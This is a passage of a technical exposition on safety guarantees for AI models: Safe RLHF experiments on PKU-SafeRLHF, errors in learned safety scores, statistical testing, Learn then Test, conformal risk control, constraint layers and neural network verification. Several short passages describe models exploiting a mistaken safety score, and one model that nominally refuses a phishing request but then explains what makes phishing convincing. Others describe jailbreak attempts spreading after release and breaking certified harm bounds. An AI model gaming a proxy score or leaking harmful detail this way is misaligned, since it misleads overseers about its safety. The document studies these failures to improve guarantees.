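All three groups ran tests on PKU-SafeRLHF, a data set in which people compared pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and safety. The reference model was a reproduction of Alpaca 7B, which gives both harmless and unsafe responses. The reward and safety scores came from the models released with Safe RLHF.

Huang and colleagues tested the ideal theory most directly. For each of eight multipliers, they compared the safety margin the formula predicts with the margin the trained network achieved on test prompts.

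| Multiplier | Predicted margin | Achieved margin, 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | −1.42 | −1.48 to −0.90 |
| 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.67 |
| 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.24 to 1.91 |
| 0.75 | 2.82 | 2.49 to 3.07 |
| 0.90 | 3.47 | 3.61 to 4.14 |
| 1.13 | 4.24 | 3.89 to 4.38 |
| 1.25 | 4.54 | 4.10 to 4.67 |
| 2.00 | 5.39 | 5.00 to 5.39 |

Six of the eight predictions fall within the interval, one of them right at its edge, and in the other two cases the network was safer than predicted. This is impressive for a formula that assumes an unlimited class, particularly because the training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and learns only small corrections to them. One would expect this result if κ is small, but it doesn't prove that κ is small, because a network can have the same average safety as the ideal policy while giving quite different responses.

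Zhang and colleagues compared the one-shot and repeated methods at required margins from 3 to 9. The one-shot method tended to fall short of the smaller margins and overshoot the larger ones, while the repeated method stayed closer to the target throughout. The repeated method also produced more helpful models at the same level of safety. Both methods trained for the same total number of passes through the data. The repeated method started from the one-shot multiplier and updated it after each pass, using 64 responses to each of 600 prompts.

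The overshoot at large margins fits the earlier finding that too few sampled responses make the one-shot multiplier too high. Margins of 9 are also well beyond the 5.4 that Huang and colleagues tested.

The repeated method is the better one here, but the theorems of Zhang and colleagues give it the weaker guarantee. Both bounds on the difference in safety from the ideal policy are of order √ν, but for equal multipliers the bound for the repeated method is at least twice as large. The bounds don't account for an important advantage of the repeated method, which is that it measures the network itself. If there is only one best network at the networks' best multiplier, the slope of the networks' dual function there is that network's average h. This slope can't be negative at the minimum, so the network fully meets its limit, however poorly it imitates the ideal policy. The one-shot method has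 no such correction. The advantage can disappear if several networks tie, as policies A and B did earlier, or if training doesn't find the best network.

Zhang and colleagues also tested two constraints at once on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, with a fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B as the reference model. They maximized helpfulness while requiring improvements in harmlessness and humor, using 14 combinations of margins. The achieved improvements were generally close to the required ones. Helpfulness rose by 1.11 when they required 0.2 points of each, rose by 0.78 when they required 0.5, and fell by 0.02 when they required a full point. These results are encouraging because, with two constraints, a best response can violate one of them even when the duality gap is tiny. However, they come from a single family of tests on small models.

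### Errors in the score

These tests used the same scoring models to train the language models and to evaluate them. The scores only predict human judgments, so a model can meet its harm limit perfectly on them and still be harmful. Approximation, estimation and optimization error, as this theory defines them, all describe how well training solves the stated problem, which depends on those scores. If the scores are wrong, all three errors can be zero while the model exceeds the true harm limit.

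Huang and colleagues bound the damage. Suppose the learned safety score misjudges the difference between two of the reference model's responses by a root-mean-square error of $\varepsilon_g$. Then the true safety margin of the resulting policy $\hat\pi$ is at least

$$b-\frac{\varepsilon_g}{\sqrt2}\Big(1+\sqrt{W}\Big),\qquad W=\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\Big(\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\Big)^2\Big].$$

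W is 1 if the policy equals the reference model and grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model rarely gives. If the policy gives only responses that made up one in a thousand of the reference model's, W is 1,000 and the bound allows a shortfall of 23 times $\varepsilon_g$. The score's accuracy on the reference model's responses therefore becomes a weaker guide to its accuracy on the policy's responses as W grows.

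The actual shortfall in safety can come close to the bound. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference model's responses is harmful, and these responses earn 1 point more reward than the others. The learned safety score rates all responses the same, overrating the harmful ones by 1 point. With β = 0.1, training toward the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a harmful response by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Harmful responses then make up 96% of the total, and true safety falls by 0.96 points while the learned score doesn't change. The error $\varepsilon_g$ is only 0.045, for which the bound allows a shortfall of 0.99.

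More training or a larger network would make this worse, because either would bring the model closer to the ideal policy for the wrong score. A larger β helps by keeping the model near the reference, where the score is more accurate. With β = 1, the missed responses would make up only 0.3% of the total.

An independent judge can reveal some of these errors. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo compare responses for helpfulness and safety. Of the methods they compared, including a released Safe RLHF model, the one-shot method gave the best safety for a given level of helpfulness. They also developed a version that infers the scores from models trained on the human preferences instead of using separate scoring models. It did slightly worse, which they attribute partly to less accurate predictions of those preferences.

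Even if the safety score is accurate, the limit applies only to its average. Scores in these tests range over tens of points, so a model can raise its average by the required 5 points by making safe refusals score even higher, while still giving some dangerous responses. With the largest multiplier in the table, Huang and colleagues' model answered a request for a phishing email by saying that creating one is illegal, and then described what makes such emails convincing.

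## Which safety guarantees need no assumption about the function class?

A developer can test the finished model on fresh data, build the constraint into the network so that no output can break it, or prove that the trained network obeys it. Each method gives a guarantee about one particular network, so the guarantee holds even if the network approximates an ideal function poorly or training went badly. But these guarantees cover only the constraint, so a chatbot that refuses every question would pass. The duality theorems also compare a model's performance with the best possible.

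| Approach | Approximation and optimization error | Estimation error | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test on fresh data | The test measures their effect on the constraint | Remains, but doesn't grow with the network | A score for each output, and test data that resemble real use |
| Constraint layer | Can't cause a violation | Can't cause a violation | A formula for the constraint at every input |
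| Formal verification | The proof covers the network as trained | None for the stated set of inputs | A precise specification and a network the tools can handle |

### Testing a finished model

Suppose each of a chatbot's replies gets a harm score X between 0 and 1. The true average is R, and the average over n independent test questions is $\hat R$. For any s > 0, Markov's inequality gives

$$\Pr(R-\hat R\ge t)\le e^{-snt}\big(\mathbb E[e^{s(R-X)}]\big)^n\le e^{-snt+ns^2/8}.$$

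The second step is a lemma that Hoeffding proved in 1963 for any quantity with a range of 1. The bound is smallest at s = 4t, where it equals $e^{-2nt^2}$. To keep it below δ, the developer needs

$$n\ge\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2t^2}.$$

For t = 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 15,000 questions, whatever the size of the network. The VC bound, which covers every model in the class, required about 270 billion for the same accuracy on a network with a million weights.

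A sharper version of Hoeffding's inequality helps when harm is rare. If the true harm is at least α, the probability of a sample average of r or less, for r below α, is at most $e^{-nh(r,\alpha)}$, where

$$h(r,\alpha)=r\ln\frac r\alpha+(1-r)\ln\frac{1-r}{1-\alpha}.$$

When the sample harm is 0.005 and the limit is 0.01, the simple formula requires 60,000 questions and the sharper one about 1,940. The Occam bound requires 111 million questions for a model that takes a kilobyte to describe.

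The calculation is simpler if the test finds no failures. A model that fails with probability p passes n tests in a row with probability $(1-p)^n$. This falls below 5% once p exceeds roughly 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. So 300 tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million tests without a failure, which is a serious obstacle when failures are rare but catastrophic.

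*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies the exact binomial version of this test to a language model's responses to a single prompt. For rare harms, the test's lower bound on the probability of harm is usually zero. The paper therefore steers the model toward harmful responses and adds up the original model's probabilities of the ones it finds. The total is a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of harm, so it can be used to prove that a model exceeds a limit but not that it stays within the limit.

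All of this requires the developer to fix the model before seeing the test data. To compare 100 models fixed in advance, the developer can divide δ by 100, which raises the sample size only from 15,000 to 38,000. The same correction covers a developer who retrains after each failed test and stops at the first pass, provided the developer learns only that the model failed. The sequence of candidate models then doesn't depend on the test data. A developer who trains on the failed examples needs a new test set, because the old one has become training data.

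### Algorithms that can return nothing

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) builds the test into the learning algorithm. It calls an algorithm Seldonian if it has at most a chosen probability δ of returning a model that breaks a stated constraint. A typical Seldonian algorithm trains a candidate model on one part of its data and tests it on the rest. If the evidence that the candidate meets the constraint is too weak, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep using the existing system.

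An algorithm that never returns a model is trivially Seldonian, so the guarantee alone doesn't make an algorithm useful. The guarantee also doesn't mean that a returned model is safe with probability 95%. If training produces only unsafe candidates, up to 5% of runs can still return a model, and all of those models will be unsafe.

*SMC-ES* (2026) adds a limited performance guarantee for control policies. With confidence 1 − δ, at most a share ε of scenarios lead to a safety violation or to a total reward below a level that the algorithm outputs. A high enough level rules out a useless policy, but the guarantee doesn't show how far the policy is from the best one.

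### Choosing a safe setting for an existing model

According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but can't regulate one that somebody else trained. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) can regulate such a model if it has an adjustable setting. It treats each possible setting as a hypothesis that the data may reject.

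Suppose a filter scores how dangerous each question looks, and the chatbot refuses any question above a threshold. The harm limit α is 0.01. The procedure works as follows:

1. List some thresholds before looking at the calibration data, which here are 2,000 fresh questions.
2. For each threshold, measure the average harm and compute a p-value. This bounds the probability of measuring so little harm if the true harm were above the limit. The formula $e^{-nh(\hat R,\alpha)}$ works when $\hat R$ is below the limit. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the smaller of this and a second bound.
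3. Keep the thresholds whose p-values are small enough, after correcting for the number of tests.
4. Deploy any threshold that remains, such as the most helpful one. If none remains, don't deploy the model.

The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of thresholds. Alternatively, the developer can start with the strictest threshold, test each one at the full δ and stop at the first failure. With δ = 0.05, four thresholds might give these results:

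| Threshold | Measured harm | p-value | Bonferroni (0.0125) | In order (0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest | 0.001 | 0.000001 | Pass | Pass |
| Strict | 0.003 | 0.001 | Pass | Pass |
| Moderate | 0.005 | 0.045 | Fail | Pass |
| Lenient | 0.007 | 0.36 | Fail | Fail |

Testing in order allows the moderate threshold, so the chatbot can answer more questions. With probability at least 95%, every threshold that passes keeps the true harm within the limit. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that this holds regardless of how good the original model is. With a bad model, the only thresholds that pass may be ones that make the chatbot refuse nearly everything.

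Conformal risk control makes a weaker promise in return for a less cautious setting. It needs a setting λ for which raising λ never increases the loss on any example. With losses between 0 and B, it chooses

$$\hat\lambda=\inf\Big\{\lambda:\ \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha\Big\}.$$

The expected loss on a new example is then at most α, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) notes that this expectation also averages over the calibration data. For the chatbot, this rule allows a measured harm of up to 0.0095. If every reply is either harmful or harmless and the threshold can take any value, the true harm rate exceeds 0.01 for about 47% of calibration sets, by about 0.002 on average. A developer who calibrates once and deploys one chatbot should prefer Learn then Test.

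If raising λ can increase the loss, the guarantee may fail completely. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) constructs cases where the expected loss is arbitrarily close to its maximum B. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes one repair, which replaces the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. This restores the guarantee but can be very cautious. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead relies on stability, which roughly means that one more example has little effect on the chosen setting.

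### Building the constraint into the network

A sigmoid output can't leave the range from 0 to 1, whatever the weights are. Constraint layers extend this idea to more complicated limits. Suppose the output f(x) must satisfy one linear inequality, $a(x)^\top f(x)\le b(x)$, where a and b may depend on the input. A final layer can move any output that violates it to the nearest point that doesn't:

$$\mathcal P(f)(x)=f(x)-\frac{a(x)}{\|a(x)\|^2}\max\{0,\ a(x)^\top f(x)-b(x)\}.$$

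*HardNet* (Min and Azizan, 2024) gives the example of a network with two outputs, the first of which must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, the paper's correction layer changes an output of (3, 5) to (4, 4). Gradients can pass through this layer, so the network trains with it in place and learns to produce outputs that do well once corrected.

The layer doesn't make the network less expressive in the sense of universal approximation. Let $f^\star$ be a target that satisfies the constraint, so the layer leaves it unchanged. Moving two points to their nearest points in a convex set never increases the distance between them. Therefore

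$$\|\mathcal P(f)-f^\star\|=\|\mathcal P(f)-\mathcal P(f^\star)\|\le\|f-f^\star\|.$$

After the correction, a network that was within ν of the target is still within ν and satisfies the constraint exactly. The parametrization gap can still lower performance, but the limits no longer need to be tightened to allow for it.

HardNet handles several linear constraints with a different correction, which doesn't change the value of any constraint the output already meets. This correction can increase the distance to the target by a constant factor, but Min and Azizan show that universal approximation still holds. They require the constraints at each input to be compatible and linearly independent, so there can't be more constraints than outputs (a lower and an upper limit on the same quantity count as one constraint).

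In the HardNet test, a simulated vehicle had to avoid two obstacles. A plain network had an average cost of 422 but broke the safety constraints badly. Adding a penalty for violations gave a cost of 480 with small violations. HardNet had no violations at a cost of 519, compared with 948 for a conventional safe controller. HardNet's cost was about 8% higher than the penalty method's, which seems worthwhile here for eliminating violations.

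Later layers relax the requirements:

- *CAffNet* (2026) allows any number of linear constraints, including redundant ones, and is still a universal approximator.
- *Pinet* (2025) projects outputs onto convex sets that can change with the input.
- *End-to-End Probabilistic Framework for Learning with Hard Constraints* (2025) proves universal approximation for a projection layer with convex constraints.
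- *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning* (2026) proves it for a different kind of layer, which increases approximation errors by at most a constant factor.

For nonlinear constraints, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly approximates the constraint with a straight line and corrects the output a little. The violation shrinks toward zero but need not reach it. For the constraint y² ≤ 1, the undamped version of the correction takes y from 2 to 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, but never exactly to 1. Using a slightly stricter limit would solve that problem. The proof assumes that a violated constraint always has enough slope to determine the direction of the correction. Each correction requires solving a system with one equation per constraint, and *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) develops the method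 for larger problems.

A constraint layer also can't make conflicting goals compatible. No continuous policy solves the obstacle problem of Zou and colleagues from every starting position. A continuous constraint layer could prevent the collisions, but then some vehicles would never arrive.

The main limitation is that the developer must be able to evaluate the constraint for every input. That is possible for a power limit or for a vehicle with known dynamics. In a chatbot, a layer can set the probability of a forbidden word to zero, but nobody has a formula for whether a complete answer helps someone build a weapon. The layer could use a learned harm score instead, but it would then enforce the score's mistakes too.

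### Proving that a trained network is safe

Formal verification tries to prove that a property holds for every input in a stated set. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image that differs from a given photo by at most 1/255 of the brightness range at each pixel, and the property might be that each image gets the same label as the photo.

The simplest method computes an interval for each unit, layer by layer, but these intervals can be far too wide. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the example of two inputs between −1 and 1, whose sum and difference each lie between −2 and 2. Adding the sum to the difference gives twice the first input, which also lies between −2 and 2, but interval arithmetic returns −4 to 4 because it treats the sum and difference as independent. The excess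 width compounds over many layers. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used intervals for some intermediate steps, the final bounds moved by up to 5.6 in a four-layer network and up to 792 in a six-layer one.

Better methods track such relations with linear bounds. If the bounds are still too loose, the tool splits the problem into cases, for example by whether a ReLU unit is on or off, and bounds each case separately. Enough splitting settles the question, but the number of cases can grow exponentially, and the general problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks.

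*Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) proves that for any continuous function and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network that approximates the function and whose interval bounds on every box of inputs are within that tolerance of the function's true range. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends the result to many other activation functions. But the network may be enormous. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes its construction as likely exponential in the size of the input domain.

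Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved in 2021, however, that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid specification over those points that interval analysis can't prove. The two results are compatible because the first allows us to choose a network that fits a given function within some tolerance, while the second starts with a fixed network and shows that there is a specification that interval analysis can't prove for it. Neither result shows whether ordinary training will produce a network that is easy to verify.

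Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

Factors other than a network's size also make verification hard. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters, though some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it proved 123 of 200 properties, with a limit of 100 seconds per property. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200. But this set of problems was a poor test of whether a tool's proofs are correct, because the α,β-CROWN team, which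 had proposed it, had removed most of the false properties. On other problems, ten of ACT's answers were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, had at least one such answer, so a claimed proof depends on software that may contain bugs. Many tools also use exact arithmetic in their analysis, while the deployed network rounds its numbers. Rounding can affect the result for inputs very close to the boundary of a property.

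Networks trained with verification in mind are easier to verify but less accurate. One such network in the competition classified 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0% against changes of 2/255 per pixel. For a network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Across six such networks, 5% of 60,000 verification attempts timed out after 1,000 seconds.

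Nothing comparable is available for language models. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) still calls certification a fundamental challenge and looks for simpler mathematical models of transformers that would be easier to analyze. Even a much faster verifier would need a precise definition of a harmful response. Nazeri and colleagues use a classifier or human moderators to recognize harmful responses, which works for testing but doesn't provide that definition.

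A small filter in front of a language model is a more realistic target. One set of problems in the competition used classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that take numerical summaries of sentences as input and detect medical questions or questions about whether the user is talking to a robot. The best tools settled all 1,080 problems, but 662 of the properties were false, even though the classifiers had been trained to satisfy them. The proofs also cover only the classifier and a box around the numerical summaries of known rewordings, so a new rewording could fall outside the box.

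### When the data change

The statistical guarantees assume that the test data resemble the data in use. Learn then Test requires independent examples from the same distribution, and conformal risk control requires exchangeable ones, meaning their order carries no information. If the distribution changes after testing, the average of a loss between 0 and 1 can rise by as much as the share of probability that moves to different inputs. A shift in 1% of a chatbot's questions can therefore raise its average harm from a certified 0.01 to 0.02.

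Suppose that attempts to trick the chatbot make up 0.1% of the test questions and always succeed. They contribute 0.001 to the average harm. If they grow to 2% of the questions after release, they contribute 0.02, which alone is twice the limit. Such a shift is quite likely, because people share tricks that work. More test questions from the old distribution wouldn't help.

If the developer knows how much more or less common each kind of input has become, reweighting the calibration data can correct for the change, as Tibshirani, Foygel Barber, Candès and Ramdas showed for conformal prediction in 2019. Reweighting doesn't help with a kind of attack that was absent from the calibration data. Repeated testing on recent questions can reveal the problem, but only after some harm has occurred.

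Formal proofs hold for every input in the stated set, however often it occurs. But when a tool certifies 66% of test images, that percentage is an estimate from a sample, and it may be lower for photos from a different camera. A constraint layer makes every output satisfy a formula, but the formula may stop matching the world. For example, a layer designed to prevent collisions relies on a model of how the vehicle moves. On ice, the vehicle may slide into an obstacle even though every output satisfies the formula.
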